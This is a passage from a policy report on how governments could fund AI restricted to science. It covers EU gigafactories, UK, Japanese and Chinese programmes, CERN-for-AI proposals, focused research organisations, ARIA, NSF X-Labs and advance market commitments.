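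The gigafactories are already late. Bids were due on 12 November 2026, but in October the Commission moved the deadline to 3 December after receiving none, according to Economía Digital's *Europa amplía el plazo para las gigafactorías de IA* (2026). The absence of bids was weak evidence of a lack of interest, since bidders often wait until the last moment. The later delays suggest more serious trouble. EuroHPC JU's *Call for tenders for the selection of Artificial Intelligence Gigafactory Consortia* (2026) sets a deadline of 4 February 2027 for medium sites so that governments can finish approving their share of the money. The deadline for large sites is now 30 December, according to El Derecho's *Bruselas amplía la convocatoria para las gigafactorías de IA de la UE* (2026).

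Stanciuc (2026), in *EU leaders meet in Dublin for the bloc's first AI summit*, blames a dispute between member states over the next EU budget, which would have to fund the second phase. If the Commission chooses the winners in early 2027, the first sites should open by about the end of 2028.

### The United Kingdom: data, computers and company partnerships

The UK government published an *AI for Science Strategy* in November 2025, backed by up to £137 million. The science ministry leads it, and faster drug discovery is its first goal. Its plans cover data, computing and training for scientists, with no single large model at the centre. (ARIA, a separate British research agency, chooses its own programmes.)

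The United Kingdom's main hardware is the AI Research Resource, a group of public machines that researchers and small companies can apply to use for free. Isambard-AI in Bristol, which cost £225 million and opened fully in July 2025, has 5,448 NVIDIA chips, each roughly as fast as an H100. A training run like Evo 2's would take about 19 days on the whole machine. In 2025, the government planned to expand the resource twentyfold by 2030.

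Isambard-AI is not limited to science. University College London and its partners have used it to train a language model that can reason in Welsh. The government could still add a condition to the application form that reserves part of the machine for models restricted to science.

OpenBind is probably the most useful British project for science-only AI. It started in 2025 with up to £8 million of public money and is based at Diamond Light Source, a national X-ray facility near Oxford. Its scientists aim to measure how proteins and small molecules fit together, and how strongly they bind, in more than 500,000 combinations. They expect to collect about 20 times as much of this data as researchers worldwide gathered in the previous 50 years.

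Binding data passes the earlier tests for a good problem. Instruments can measure it, new experiments can check a model's predictions, and the records contain almost no information about people beyond which molecules chemists thought worth trying. The UK is paying for this data, which is what restricted models most often lack. But it isn't asking anyone to build a restricted model, and whoever gets the data can also use it to train a general-purpose one.

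The UK has turned to companies for the most advanced models. In December 2025 it announced an agreement with Google DeepMind that gives British scientists priority access to some of the company's scientific AI tools. The agreement doesn't favour restricted AI, since the tools range from narrow models of DNA to a research assistant built on a general-purpose model. Google DeepMind also promised to open an automated materials laboratory in the UK.

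### Japan: RIKEN trains its own models

Japan develops scientific foundation models at RIKEN, a large public research institute funded mainly by the science ministry. RIKEN's TRIP-AGIS programme builds models for fields such as the life sciences and materials. RIKEN's scientists choose the projects within the ministry's budget. The total budget for TRIP-AGIS is unconfirmed.

The "AGIS" in the programme's name stands for "Advanced General Intelligence for Science". The programme is broader than a set of narrow predictors, because RIKEN wants models that combine several kinds of scientific data and help researchers form hypotheses. The work can include language models, so the programme restricts the purpose of the work more than it restricts what the models learn.

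RIKEN ordered a machine with 1,600 NVIDIA Blackwell chips for this kind of research. The machine would need about a month for a run like Evo 2's. RIKEN's much larger project is FugakuNEXT, which is due around 2030 and will succeed the supercomputer Fugaku. It will cost about ¥110 billion (roughly $750 million) to develop, according to press reports.

Fujitsu is designing the central processors for FugakuNEXT, and NVIDIA is designing the graphics chips. The original Fugaku used only Fujitsu processors, so Japan is now relying on a US company for the part of its main public supercomputer that matters most for AI. FugakuNEXT will run both simulations and AI, which suits models restricted to science because a team could use one system to generate training data and train on it.

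In June 2026 Japan also became the Genesis Mission's first international partner. Potomac Officers Club's *Meet Dario Gil* describes a $1 billion research effort by the US Department of Energy and Japan's science and industry ministries. The effort covers automated laboratories, quantum information, materials, fusion, biotechnology and particle physics. It is unclear how the two countries will divide the cost or how much of the money is new.

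Joint teams from US national laboratories and Japanese institutes will start with laboratories run by AI and robots. The particle physics and fusion work would be easier to restrict.

### China: scientific models built on language models

China's central policy is the State Council's "AI Plus" opinion of August 2025, which sets out how the country should use AI across the economy. Science and technology are the first of its six areas. The opinion calls for large scientific models, better research facilities and open scientific datasets. It gives no budget for science and leaves ministries, provinces and institutes to carry out these plans.

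The same part of the opinion also encourages researchers in philosophy and the social sciences to work with AI. A system that helps study society has to learn something about people, so official Chinese policy has a goal that a restricted programme would forbid.

The Chinese Academy of Sciences, the country's largest public research body, released a model called ScienceOne in July 2025. It is intended to handle scientific data such as spectra and waveforms, search about 170 million papers and operate several hundred scientific tools. According to the academy's notes on the open versions, the smaller ones started from Alibaba's Qwen3 and the largest from DeepSeek-R1, both of which are general-purpose language models.

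ScienceOne would therefore fail the starting-weights clause suggested earlier, however much scientific training the academy added. Its cost and the number of scientists who use it are unconfirmed. Building on an existing model was almost certainly much cheaper than training one of that size from scratch, which helps explain why a public laboratory would do so.

China's national computing network is meant to make machines across the country available as one system. In 2022 the government began a programme to build data centres around eight hubs, many of them in western regions with cheap electricity. A separate service, the National Supercomputing Internet, opened in 2024 and lets users find computing time and scientific software from different centres. It is unconfirmed how much of this capacity is suitable for large training runs and how much goes to science. Linking distant centres helps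 distribute many small jobs, but a single large training run works best on chips in one place.

### Who trains models, who buys access and whose chips they use

| Programme | Who decides | New money | Hardware | Models | General-purpose models excluded? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU: RAISE | European Commission | €108 million pilot, plus pledges of uncertain value | Shared EuroHPC machines | Grant-funded models in four fields; CERN and Mistral's physics model | No |
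| EU: gigafactories | EuroHPC and 18 member states; companies run the sites | €1 billion firm from the EU, at least matched by states | Up to seven sites, mostly with US chips at first | Whatever customers train, plus hosted models | No |
| UK | Science ministry | Up to £137 million for the strategy; some computing is separate | Isambard-AI and smaller machines, with US chips | Mostly data and access, including to Google DeepMind's tools | No |
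| Japan | Science ministry and RIKEN | FugakuNEXT about ¥110 billion; TRIP-AGIS unconfirmed; $1 billion shared with the US | NVIDIA machines; FugakuNEXT adds Fujitsu processors | RIKEN's own scientific models | No known rule |
| China | State Council, ministries and the Academy of Sciences | Unconfirmed | National network; share of foreign chips unconfirmed | ScienceOne, built on Chinese language models | No known rule |

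RIKEN and the Chinese Academy of Sciences develop models with their own staff, although the academy builds on companies' models. The EU pays teams to build fairly small models and depends on Mistral for its most ambitious one. The UK puts more effort into datasets and access. A government that wants to control training data from the beginning should copy RIKEN.

Outside China, nearly all advanced AI chips come from US companies. Bidders in the EU's gigafactory tender are only encouraged to add European chips in the second phase, but they are expected to have European software running within four years of opening. The Commission has signed letters of intent with AMD, Nvidia and Qualcomm to help the sites get hardware. El Derecho links the letters to a recent EU–US trade deal. China has more domestic suppliers, partly because US export controls have limited what it can buy.

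Relying on someone else's general-purpose model affects what a programme's own model learns, whether the developer is in California or Hangzhou. Relying on foreign chips doesn't, though it could leave a programme without replacements or upgrades if relations with the supplier's country worsened. A government with limited money for independence should therefore spend it first on data and on people who can train models, and buy whatever chips it can get.

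The UK could try this at small scale with existing resources. It could use a reserved part of Isambard-AI to train a model from random weights on OpenBind's data to predict how drugs bind to proteins. Diamond's scientists could then test the predictions on combinations they had not yet released.

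## Pooling money across countries: a CERN for AI

Few countries could on their own pay $7 billion to $15 billion a year for a frontier-scale restricted model, but several could share the cost. The usual example is CERN, which 12 European countries founded in 1954. Scientists and politicians often call for a "CERN for AI", but they mean very different institutions, most of which would build AI that learns about people.

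### How CERN works

CERN's *Convention for the Establishment of a European Organization for Nuclear Research* (1953) is a treaty under which members pay in proportion to their national income, averaged over three years. The council resets the shares every three years. Countries that join late also pay towards equipment that earlier members already bought.

Every CERN member has one vote on the council, whatever it pays. Suppose a group of countries adopted the same rule for an AI project costing €10.5 billion a year and split the cost in proportion to national income. A country with 20 percent of the group's income would pay €2.1 billion a year and one with 1 percent would pay €105 million, but each would have one vote. Large countries might well refuse to join on those terms.

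Most council decisions need a simple majority. Adopting the budget takes two thirds of the members voting, and approving a new programme takes two thirds of all members. Members pay only for the programmes they join, though each must join at least one of the main ones. A director-general runs the laboratory, and its staff may not take instructions from any government.

Article II restricts CERN to research on high-energy particles and cooperation in nuclear research, rules out any "concern with work for military requirements", and requires CERN to make its results generally available. These limits can change only if every member state accepts the change in writing. A science-only centre could protect its ban on data about people in the same way and decide on new programmes by a two-thirds vote.

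Governments can leave CERN more easily than its reputation suggests. The treaty barred withdrawal only for its first seven years, which ended in 1961. Since then, a member that gives notice can leave at the end of the following financial year, unless it has joined a programme with a minimum term. CERN's stability therefore depends mostly on its members wanting to stay. The treaty also allows more than one laboratory, so it does not require everyone to work in one place.

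### The proposals that borrow the name

Juijn, Pataki and colleagues give the most detailed costs in *CERN for AI*, a 2024 paper for the Centre for Future Generations, a Brussels think tank. They ask for €30 billion to €35 billion over three years and estimate the cost at €31.5 billion. Of this, €13 billion would buy 200,000 NVIDIA units with two AI chips each, €5 billion would connect them, and €6.5 billion would pay for buildings and cooling. Another €4.5 billion would employ 3,000 people at an average of €500,000 a year. Energy and other running costs make up the rest. At 25 percent utilisation, the 400,000 chips could finish the 2026 frontier training run in about four months.

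The money is meant to produce "trustworthy" AI, reliable enough for hospitals and public services. The Centre for Future Generations' *Building CERN for AI* proposes focusing on general-purpose models, on the grounds that they increasingly match or beat specialised ones, but leaves room for narrower models in fields such as materials science. Outside researchers would do much of the work openly, while in-house teams would handle sensitive subjects such as cybersecurity under tighter security. The institution would publish its early models, license more dangerous ones to vetted companies, and keep the most dangerous on its own computers.

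The think tank rejects a CERN-style treaty as too slow. It prefers a Joint Undertaking, a body under EU law that can take money from the EU, governments and companies. EuroHPC, which is a Joint Undertaking, was operating ten months after it was proposed. But EuroHPC has struggled to hire, and EU auditors found that it had only 36 staff after its 2023 recruitment drive.

Holger Hoos and Morten Irgens, who lead CAIRNE, a confederation of European AI laboratories, want something much closer to CERN itself. They call for a treaty-based, publicly funded research centre, concentrated in one place and independent of both companies and the European Commission, to end Europe's dependence on AI developed elsewhere. Their argument draws on a CAIRNE report from December 2025, according to CESAER's *Europe needs a pan-European research centre for artificial intelligence* (2026). They do not say which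 models the centre would train, but replacing imported AI would almost certainly require general-purpose ones.

Scientists meeting in Bologna made a similar appeal for a compact public centre. Signatories of their manifesto include the physicist Giorgio Parisi and the AI researcher Yann LeCun. In *What will the European Research Centre on Artificial Intelligence look like?*, Tremolada asks who would pay and which countries would give up some control over their own science.

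The Commission's scientific advisers proposed a different design in April 2024, the European Distributed Institute for AI in Science (EDIRAS). It would give publicly funded researchers computing power, cloud storage and training at sites across Europe. *How Europe can show leadership for AI in science* (Grobert, Kruusmaa and Melloni, 2024) argues that a single centre would draw the best people away from universities. It also cites the UK's Alan Turing Institute, where reviewers called the centralised governance "a hindrance" because it did not represent the whole research community. This criticism is better evidence against an unrepresentative board than against a single site, and CERN avoids the problem by giving every member a vote.

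EDIRAS seems the closest match to science-only AI, but the advisers count the social sciences and humanities as science. The Scientific Advice Mechanism's *Successful and timely uptake of Artificial Intelligence in science in the EU* (2024) recommends language models for science and suggests personalised healthcare and social cohesion as priorities, both of which need data about people.

Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, has the most ambitious goal. *Hassabis on the future of AI* (New Savanna, 2026) reproduces his remarks at Davos about an international equivalent of CERN where the best researchers would complete "the final steps" to artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI with the full range of human mental abilities. Philosophers, economists and social scientists would help decide what the technology is for. Like many supporters of restricted AI, Hassabis wants this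 work to be slow and careful, but it would produce the most general-purpose system possible.

| Proposal | Purpose | Budget | Members | Secrecy | General-purpose models? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Centre for Future Generations | Trustworthy AI under European control | €30–35 billion over three years | EU and nearby partners, the UK, Switzerland and Canada | Two security levels | Yes, as the main aim |
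| Hoos and Irgens | Technological independence | None named | EU states and like-minded countries | No rule proposed | Very likely |
| EDIRAS | AI for researchers in every discipline | None in the advisers' summary | Publicly funded researchers across the EU | Favours transparent public models | Language models for science, at least |
| Hassabis | A careful route to AGI | None named | Ideally the whole world | No rule proposed | Yes |

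### What a science-only version would need

Hoos and Irgens' centre would be the easiest to restrict to science, because they have left its research programme open. Its founders could write a purpose clause confining it to models trained on measurements of nature, simulations and formal proofs. The Centre for Future Generations' proposal would have to give up its main mission and keep only the side programmes, such as materials. It would also have to drop a planned dataset of Europeans' anonymised health records, at least if the rule excluded all data about people. EDIRAS would need to exclude the social sciences and build predictors instead of research assistants. Hassabis's project could not be restricted to science without losing its purpose.

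An international AI centre restricted to science should not copy CERN's publication rule exactly, because anyone could adapt public weights for other uses. The centre could instead publish its data, code and scientific results, and let outside scientists use the model through a hosted service. Someone could still train a new model from the published data, but for a large model that would cost much more than adapting finished weights.

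A science-only centre might cost too little to need a treaty. Ten models the size of the biology model costed earlier would cost $1.1 billion to $1.4 billion over three years, less than 4 percent of the Centre for Future Generations' estimate. A large European country could afford that alone.

Shared measurements would be a better reason to pool money, since experiments can cost far more than training. A second would be to let every member inspect the training data, so that no government would have to take another's word that a model had never learned about people.

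### Does the comparison with a collider hold?

No company runs a rival to the Large Hadron Collider, so physicists who want to use the largest collider have to work with CERN. AI researchers, by contrast, can work for OpenAI or Google, which pay extremely well. The Centre for Future Generations' plan comes to about €10.5 billion a year, roughly 1.6 percent of what the 14 largest listed data-centre operators are expected to invest in 2026.

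Juijn and colleagues answer that Europe should back several neglected approaches at once, accepting that some will fail, rather than try to beat US companies at their current methods. That is a sensible plan for research, but it fits badly with Reddel and Pataki's proposal, in *Why the Commission must think bigger on CERN for AI*, that the institution sell its models and pay dividends to its members. Customers would compare those models with the best US ones, and a research centre that had deliberately avoided proven methods might have little to sell for years.

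A restricted centre could mostly avoid that competition by choosing fields such as collider physics.

Colliders also last much longer than AI chips. CERN's Proton Synchrotron first ran in 1959 and still feeds particles to newer machines, whereas the Centre for Future Generations expects AI chips to last about four years. Replacing €18 billion of chips and connections that often would cost €4.5 billion a year, about as much as building the Large Hadron Collider machine. If the computing power used for frontier training keeps growing fivefold a year, the hardware would fall behind even sooner, and a machine that could finish the 2026 run in four months would need about eight years for a 2028 run. The think tank suggests copying CERN's seven-year funding commitment, which would cover less than two generations of chips.

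Members could reduce this problem by buying chips together in yearly batches, negotiating long-term prices as a group, and renting out any they were not using. If they rented all their chips instead of buying them, the chips' owners would bear the risk of them becoming outdated, but Juijn and colleagues warn that this would leave Europe dependent on foreign cloud companies.

A slow start would hurt an AI project more than it hurt CERN. Almost three years passed between the first conference on a European nuclear laboratory, in December 1951, and the treaty's entry into force. At the present rate, the compute used to train frontier models would grow roughly 90-fold in that time, and nearly fourfold in the ten months that EuroHPC needed. A restricted project that did not train frontier models would lose much less by starting late.

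The last difference is military use. Nuclear research was as sensitive as any science in 1953, but CERN's founders avoided most of the trouble by choosing a branch with little use in weapons. General-purpose AI has no such branch. The Centre for Future Generations lists defence against cyberwarfare among the benefits of its plan, so its institution could not fully adopt either CERN's military clause or its publication rule. A science-only centre could start with collider physics and take on biology later, under stricter rules about what it released.

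A treaty would protect a ban on military work much better than a company's promise. When Google bought DeepMind in 2014, it agreed not to use DeepMind's technology for military purposes. Perrigo (2025), in *Google DeepMind CEO Demis Hassabis on AI in the Military*, reports that the pledge has lapsed and that Google now sells AI to armed forces, including those of the United States and Israel. Hassabis defended the change by saying the world had become much more dangerous. Governments would feel the same pressure, but under CERN's rules a single member could block a change to the ban.

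### What smaller states would get

Supporters of a distributed institute worry that a central one would serve only the countries near it. In ALLEA's *We Need a New European Institute for AI in Science*, Andrea Emilio Rizzoli, who co-chaired the review behind the advisers' proposal, asks that universities and institutes across Europe get "fair access". Hoos and Irgens reply that CERN benefits all its members because scientists come for a while and then take home what they learned.

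Researchers could also use the chips from anywhere, though Juijn and colleagues would put them on no more than five campuses. A country that paid 1 percent of the cost and received 1 percent of the computing time could use all 400,000 chips for three and a half days a year. At 25 percent utilisation, that would be enough for about 30 training runs the size of Evo 2's. If the country bought 4,000 chips of its own instead, it could do as much work in a year, but it couldn't run anything that needed more than 4,000 chips at once.

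### The Commission's version and the position in late 2026

Ursula von der Leyen said in February 2025 that she had launched the idea of a CERN for AI, and the Commission has since described its gigafactories and its AI-for-science plans as similar to one. Hoos and Irgens say the Commission is playing with words, because the gigafactories are a series of supercomputers and the science plans are largely a bundle of research grants.

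Their complaint is accurate, because neither RAISE nor the gigafactory programme has its own treaty, a single research site or a secure long-term budget. *Cern for AI seen as a positive step* (Research Professional News, 2025) quotes an early objection from Elliot Jones of the Ada Lovelace Institute that CERN's founders wanted to do more than pool resources.

The lack of a treaty is the most serious gap for a restricted programme. EU governments can change the rules of a Joint Undertaking by qualified majority, so a ban on human data would be easier to adopt than under a treaty, but also easier to remove.

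By December 2026, Europe still had no institution of the kind Hoos and Irgens want. A worldwide one looks even less likely. In Axios' *Google's Hassabis warns of AI race's hazards* (2025), Hassabis compares AI with climate policy, where he also sees too little cooperation. He has since made a more modest proposal, which *Hassabis wants a FINRA-style referee for frontier AI* (Constantin, 2026) describes as a US-led standards body funded by AI companies. It would check the most advanced models before release and could coordinate a slowdown, but it would not build models itself.

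The original CERN may offer the quickest route to a jointly funded science-only model. The collider model it plans with Mistral appears to fit within Article II of CERN's convention, so the council could make it a separate programme by a two-thirds vote. The members that joined would share the cost according to national income. The convention's ban on military work covers CERN's part of the project but does not bind Mistral. A genome model would fall outside Article II, so CERN could build one only after every member state accepted an amendment.

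## Setting up small, time-limited research organisations

A government can start on science-only AI without a treaty or a new national laboratory, because many of the missing pieces are datasets and instruments that cost tens of millions of dollars. Two kinds of organisation suit work of that size. A focused research organisation (FRO) is a non-profit whose full-time team builds one scientific tool or dataset, usually within about five years. An ARPA-style agency, modelled on the US defence research agency DARPA, lets programme managers start several teams on a problem, steer them, and stop the ones that aren't working.

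The FRO is better for a job that people can already describe, such as measuring how thousands of molecules bind to proteins, while the ARPA-style programme suits problems where nobody knows which method will work. For example, a manager could pay ten teams to look for ways to detect whether a finished model has learned about people, then drop the weakest methods after a year.

### Why shared tools go unbuilt

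Focused research organisations (FROs) try to do research that suits neither universities nor companies. Universities reward publishable results and tend to discourage large multidisciplinary teams, while companies need to make a profit and so avoid work that benefits everyone (Wu, 2023). A new instrument, for example, may need engineers on industry pay and months of debugging that no journal would publish. *Get involved*, by Convergent Research, the US non-profit that launches most FROs, lists both needs as common signs that a project won't fit in a university laboratory.

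Ordinary grants are also too small. The Institute for Progress (IFP) puts the R01, the standard US biomedical grant, at around $600,000 a year for three to five years. At the $300,000 per person assumed earlier, that pays for two people and no equipment.

Suppose a new measuring method would cost $40 million to develop and save each of 500 laboratories $200,000 a year. Together the laboratories would recover the cost in about five months, but none of them could pay for it alone. A company could develop the method and charge for it, but some laboratories would then go without, and if the company gave the method away, it would lose the $40 million.

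### What FROs have produced

According to Winn's *Former MIT researchers advance a new model for innovation*, the idea for focused research organisations (FROs) came from a group of researchers, most of whom were mapping the brain in Ed Boyden's laboratory at MIT. Two of them, Adam Marblestone and Sam Rodriques, proposed in 2020 that federal agencies fund FROs, but philanthropists mostly paid for the first ones.

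Convergent Research's *About us* reports almost $400 million raised since 2021 for almost a dozen organisations, so the average is probably below $40 million. According to UIDP, such organisations usually have 15 to 30 researchers and $30 million to $50 million over five years.

One of them, E11 Bio, is developing a way to map the wiring of mammalian brains. Its method gives cells molecular barcodes, which should help computers match each fragment in an image to its cell (E11 Bio's *Spatial Omics Scientist*). Another, Parallel Squared, works on proteomics, the large-scale measurement of proteins. It has published a design for chemical tags that would let one instrument measure up to 1,000 samples together (Convergent Research (2025)).

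In the Federation of American Scientists (FAS) interview *NSF Plans to Supercharge FRO-style Independent Labs*, Marblestone says the main results from focused research organisations (FROs) so far are a 27-fold improvement in the cost-performance of proteomics and the largest map of which drugs act on which proteins. These figures come from Convergent Research, the FRO incubator he leads, and Rodriques says in the same interview that the model is still an experiment. The results of an older case are more settled. In 2003 Paul Allen gave $100 million for an institute whose team mapped gene activity in the mouse brain, and later federal brain research relied on that work, according to FAS's *Scaling Team Science is the Important Experiment We Need*.

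Rodriques also says that some founders make the common mistake of thinking secure funding lets them ignore publishing and fundraising, so they lose the criticism that would have improved their work.

### How a single deliverable helps to hold the restriction

In April 2026 the UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA) gave £14 million to a new focused research organisation (FRO) called Meridial, which is building a microscope system to track connections between brain cells in living animals. This goal is specific enough that if Meridial started collecting chat logs, ARIA could see immediately that the microscope didn't need them. Under a broader grant to "advance AI for neuroscience", a team could justify collecting almost any dataset.

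A vaguer deliverable gives less protection. Echo Labs, which received £7 million at the same time, aims to make it possible to measure and forecast the condition of ecosystems, for uses including governance and finance (Convergent Research (2026)). Forecasting a fishery means forecasting what fishing crews will do, so a restricted version would need rules on which measurements the team may use.

An FRO's research subject also matters. Several FROs study the brain, and recordings from human brains could teach a model something about how people think. A funder could avoid this problem by funding work on enzymes or crystals instead. Convergent Research already screens proposals for risks to society and has turned down three or four on those grounds, so adding a check for human data would not be a big change.

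None of this controls how other people use the result. Convergent Research's mathematics FRO develops Lean, the proof checker that OpenAI and Anthropic used for their proofs of VP ≠ VNP. Marblestone says FRO software has helped create an AI-for-mathematics industry with companies worth more than $1 billion. Lean contains almost no information about people, but much of its benefit has gone to developers of general-purpose models.

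### Agencies that start and stop teams

The UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA) is the clearest recent attempt to copy DARPA. The government backed it with £800 million, according to ITPro's *What is the Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA)?*. ARIA's *Annual Report + Accounts 2025—26* (2026) shows that in March 2026 it had 86 staff and 15 programmes, and had committed more than £500 million to over 200 teams. It spent £152.3 million in 2025-26, against a limit of £183.9 million. ARIA says it does not try to spend the full amount, because directors adjust funding as results come in.

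One programme, on engineering the DNA of mitochondria (the parts of cells that supply energy), has £55 million for 10 to 15 projects (ARIA (2025)). That averages about £3.7 million to £5.5 million per project, enough for a serious attempt at a method but not for a large AI model.

ARIA's directors have used their freedom to change their programmes. They changed parts of a programme on safe AI because the technology was moving so fast, and doubled the investment in cheaper AI hardware, including £50 million for a new test laboratory. The arrangement also makes a programme depend heavily on one person. For example, work on a programme to help communities make decisions together has paused while its director is on extended leave.

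A director with the power to redirect a programme can turn it towards human data. ARIA's general remit would not restrict a programme to science, because its portfolio includes AI agents that negotiate on people's behalf as well as research on cells. The government would have to set the restriction when it approves the programme and leave all other decisions to the director.

Nobody can yet say whether ARIA is good value. It began evaluating its programmes yearly in 2025–26, but it does this itself, and its external auditors check the accounts rather than the science. Grove (2026), in *how will we know if Aria is hitting the right notes?*, asks how ARIA can prove its worth while the UK's main research funder is cutting back some of its grants.

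The US has more experience. ARPA-E, its agency for advanced energy research, has put roughly $2.9 billion into more than 475 projects since 2009, and those projects later attracted over $7.6 billion of private money, according to Renaissance Philanthropy's *Rethinking AI for Science Funding*. Some of that investment might have happened anyway. Private investment would also be a bad measure of success for restricted AI, because investors would often prefer the team to drop the restriction.

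Other copies of DARPA have had more trouble. The Department of Homeland Security's version, HSARPA, never got firm control of the money Congress had intended for it, so its managers lacked the freedom the model depends on. Civilian agencies also usually have to find a customer for what they develop, whereas DARPA has a likely one in the armed forces. A science-only programme could reduce this problem by signing up a user at the start, such as a national laboratory that needs the tool.

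ARPA-H, created in 2022, funds health research. IFP argues that both DARPA and ARPA-H rely on project grants and don't give teams the long-term support that big AI projects need. Strictly restricting AI to science would also be awkward in health, because medical records contain a lot about how patients behave and how doctors think. A programme on cells or proteins would avoid most of that information.

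### The US X-Labs

In August 2025 IFP proposed that federal agencies fund 25 independent "X-Labs", each with $10 million to $50 million a year for seven years. Some would work like FROs, while others would do open-ended research or pass money on to smaller teams. AIP reports that Caleb Watney, who wrote the proposal, thought the idea of flexible block grants had been circulating for some time.

The National Science Foundation (NSF) announced a similar scheme, Tech Labs, that December. It has since renamed the scheme X-Labs and promised up to $1.5 billion over ten years (NSF). FAS puts this at about 2 percent of the agency's research budget. FAS also reports that the economist Pierre Azoulay doubts that government funding is the right way to expand independent laboratories.

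A team first gets up to $1.5 million for 9 to 12 months of preparation. If it passes a review, it can get up to $50 million a year for two to three years, and after another review it may win a further term. NSF pays only for milestones it has accepted. The preparatory phase was due to start in December 2026, according to R&D World's *NSF’s $1.5 billion X-Labs initiative promises flexibility but leaves key questions unanswered*. NSF's website listed no awards early that month, so the scheme has no results to judge.

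X-Labs must be independent, so a parent institution such as a university may not control their spending, research direction, hiring or intellectual property. X-Labs can also renegotiate their milestones with NSF. These terms should help a team move quickly, but a restriction written only into the milestones would be easy to negotiate away. NSF also wants X-Labs to produce technology that private investors will expand, and asks for plans that actively pursue commercial use. An X-Lab whose AI is restricted to science would need an exception to that policy in its main contract.

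Some X-Labs topics suit a science-only team better than others. University of Colorado Boulder's *NSF X-Labs Initiative* summarises two of the five topics. "From Sequence to Function" covers ways to design proteins and genomes that behave predictably. Suggested work includes models of how proteins interact with other molecules, and new ways to collect training data for those models. A science-only team could apply without changing its plans, and proposals are due on 8 February 2027. The topic on AI for physical systems includes robots that adapt to people, which a model restricted to science could not support.

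### What these budgets can buy

| Organisation | Usual money | What it could supply |
|---|---|---|
| FRO | $30–50 million over five years | One dataset, a measuring tool, or a small model |
| ARIA programme | £55 million in one case, split among 10–15 projects | Competing methods, benchmarks and tests |
| NSF X-Lab | Up to $50 million a year for two to three years | A biology-sized model and some of its data |
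| IFP's proposed X-Lab | $70–350 million over seven years | A biology-sized model, with money left in the larger awards to maintain it |

Salaries take most of an FRO's budget. Twenty people at $300,000 a year cost $30 million over five years, which leaves $10 million of a $40 million budget. That would cover a final training run like Evo 2's, but not the experiments and failed runs that come before it. It would easily cover a model the size of those used for weather forecasting, which costs about $6 million.

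An X-Lab that received the full $50 million a year for three years could just afford the biology-sized model, estimated earlier to cost $110 million to $140 million. At that level of funding, NSF's $1.5 billion would pay for ten labs. The whole $1.5 billion would cover at most 7 percent of a frontier-scale project.

Small organisations are probably most useful before a large training run. Rodriques suggests an FRO could make a measurement cheaper so that a later federal programme could collect data or train a foundation model. The single-cell dataset described earlier would cost $100 million at 10 cents per cell. A 27-fold price cut, like the one reported for proteomics, would reduce that to less than $4 million, so a $40 million FRO that achieved this would save more than it cost on the first dataset.

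Benchmarks are a good job for a separate small team, because a laboratory that builds a model has an interest in an easy test.

### When the term ends

A focused research organisation (FRO) can close, become a permanent non-profit, license its technology or start a company. Convergent Research says that academics and non-profits will keep free research use of the technology whichever commercial route an FRO takes. This protects their access but does not limit what companies do with the technology.

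Forest Neurotech shows how quickly an FRO's purpose can change. Convergent Research incubated it, and it launched in 2023 to develop small ultrasound devices for studying and treating the brain. Eric Schmidt, the former head of Google, gave it $14 million (Los Angeles Business Journal), and it promised to share its tools and research with other scientists (Business Wire). By January 2026 it had a commercial spin-off, Merge Labs, whose founders included several people from Forest. WIRED's *OpenAI Invests in Sam Altman’s New Brain-Tech Startup Merge Labs* says that Forest will continue as a non-profit and work with the company.

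Merge Labs raised $252 million (*Neurotech Notables #46* (2026)), 18 times Schmidt's gift. OpenAI's *Investing in Merge Labs* (2026) describes brain interfaces as a natural way for anyone to interact with AI. Forest never promised to be science-only, and nobody broke a rule. But a restricted project could also move beyond science in two or three years, well before its planned end, if investors found a use for its work that involved people.

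A government could write the end of the organisation's term into the first contract. It could hold back the last payment until the team had deposited its data, code and model weights with a public laboratory. It could attach the limits on use to the weights and patents, so that the limits bound any company that later bought or licensed them. NSF's rule that an X-Lab controls its own intellectual property would have to allow for this. No contract could stop staff from taking their knowledge to a new employer.

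A dataset stays useful after its makers leave if somebody pays to store it, but a model may need retraining within months, as ECMWF found. IFP would let at most 70 percent of its 25 X-Labs renew, so at least 8 would close after seven years. Any model those labs had built would need a permanent host with staff who could retrain it, and the funder should choose that host before training begins.

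## Paying for results: purchase commitments and prizes

An X-Lab gets its preparation money before it has achieved anything. Pull funding, such as a prize or an advance market commitment, pays out only when a team delivers, so officials don't have to guess which team will succeed. The promised sum must still be large enough to persuade a team to try.

### When a developer will invest

A developer that only wants to make money will invest if

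p × V / (1 + r)^T > C

where p is its chance of getting paid, V is the payment, T is the number of years until it arrives, r is the yearly return the developer could earn elsewhere, and C is the cost in today's money.

Suppose a developer could spend $125 million to build the biology-sized model costed earlier. It has a 50 percent chance of success, would be paid after five years, and wants a return of 10 percent a year. A promise of $500 million is then worth $155 million today, more than the cost, so the developer invests. The table adds one problem at a time to this example.

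| Situation | Chance of payment | Value today of a $500 million promise | Promise needed to cover the cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| No rivals, trusted buyer, fixed test | 50% | $155 million | $403 million |
| One equally good rival | 37.5% | $116 million | $537 million |
| Also a 20% chance that the government won't pay | 30% | $93 million | $671 million |
| Also a 25% chance that a late specification rules out the developer's design | 22.5% | $70 million | $895 million |

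Only the first to succeed gets paid. If both the developer and the rival succeed, each is equally likely to be first, so the rival's entry cuts the developer's chance of being paid to three quarters of what it was. That reduction alone makes the investment a bad one, unless the developer expects the rival to stay out.

Companies have reason to doubt that a buyer will pay enough to cover their investment. In the model in *Designing Advance Market Commitments for New Vaccines* (Kremer, Levin and Snyder, 2020), once a company has spent its money, the buyer can bargain the price down towards the cost of producing one more unit. A company that expects this may never start. Economists call this the hold-up problem, and it could be severe for AI because copying a finished model costs almost nothing.

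The usual remedy is to lock the money in a separate account, but in the model the commitment works only if the buyer can't get unspent money back. If it can, every dollar it pays out still costs it a dollar, so it bargains as hard as it would without the account.

Governments find it difficult to keep money reserved for future purchases. In 2004 the US Congress set aside $5.6 billion over ten years for Project BioShield, a scheme to buy vaccines and treatments against biological and other attacks. Congress later moved some of the money to other uses.

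### The pneumococcal vaccine commitment

The best-documented purchase commitment was for vaccines against pneumococcus, a bacterium that was killing more than 700,000 young children a year in developing countries. *Advance Market Commitments* (Kremer, Levin and Snyder, 2020) reviews its first ten years. All three researchers helped design the commitment, so they have some interest in its reputation.

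Five countries and the Gates Foundation pledged $1.5 billion to a vaccine fund in 2007. Two years later GAVI, which buys vaccines for poor countries, invited companies to compete for ten-year supply contracts at no more than $3.50 a dose. In return, each company got a share of the fund in proportion to the supply it promised. Poor countries needed about 200 million doses a year, so a company that promised 30 million a year secured 15 percent, or $225 million.

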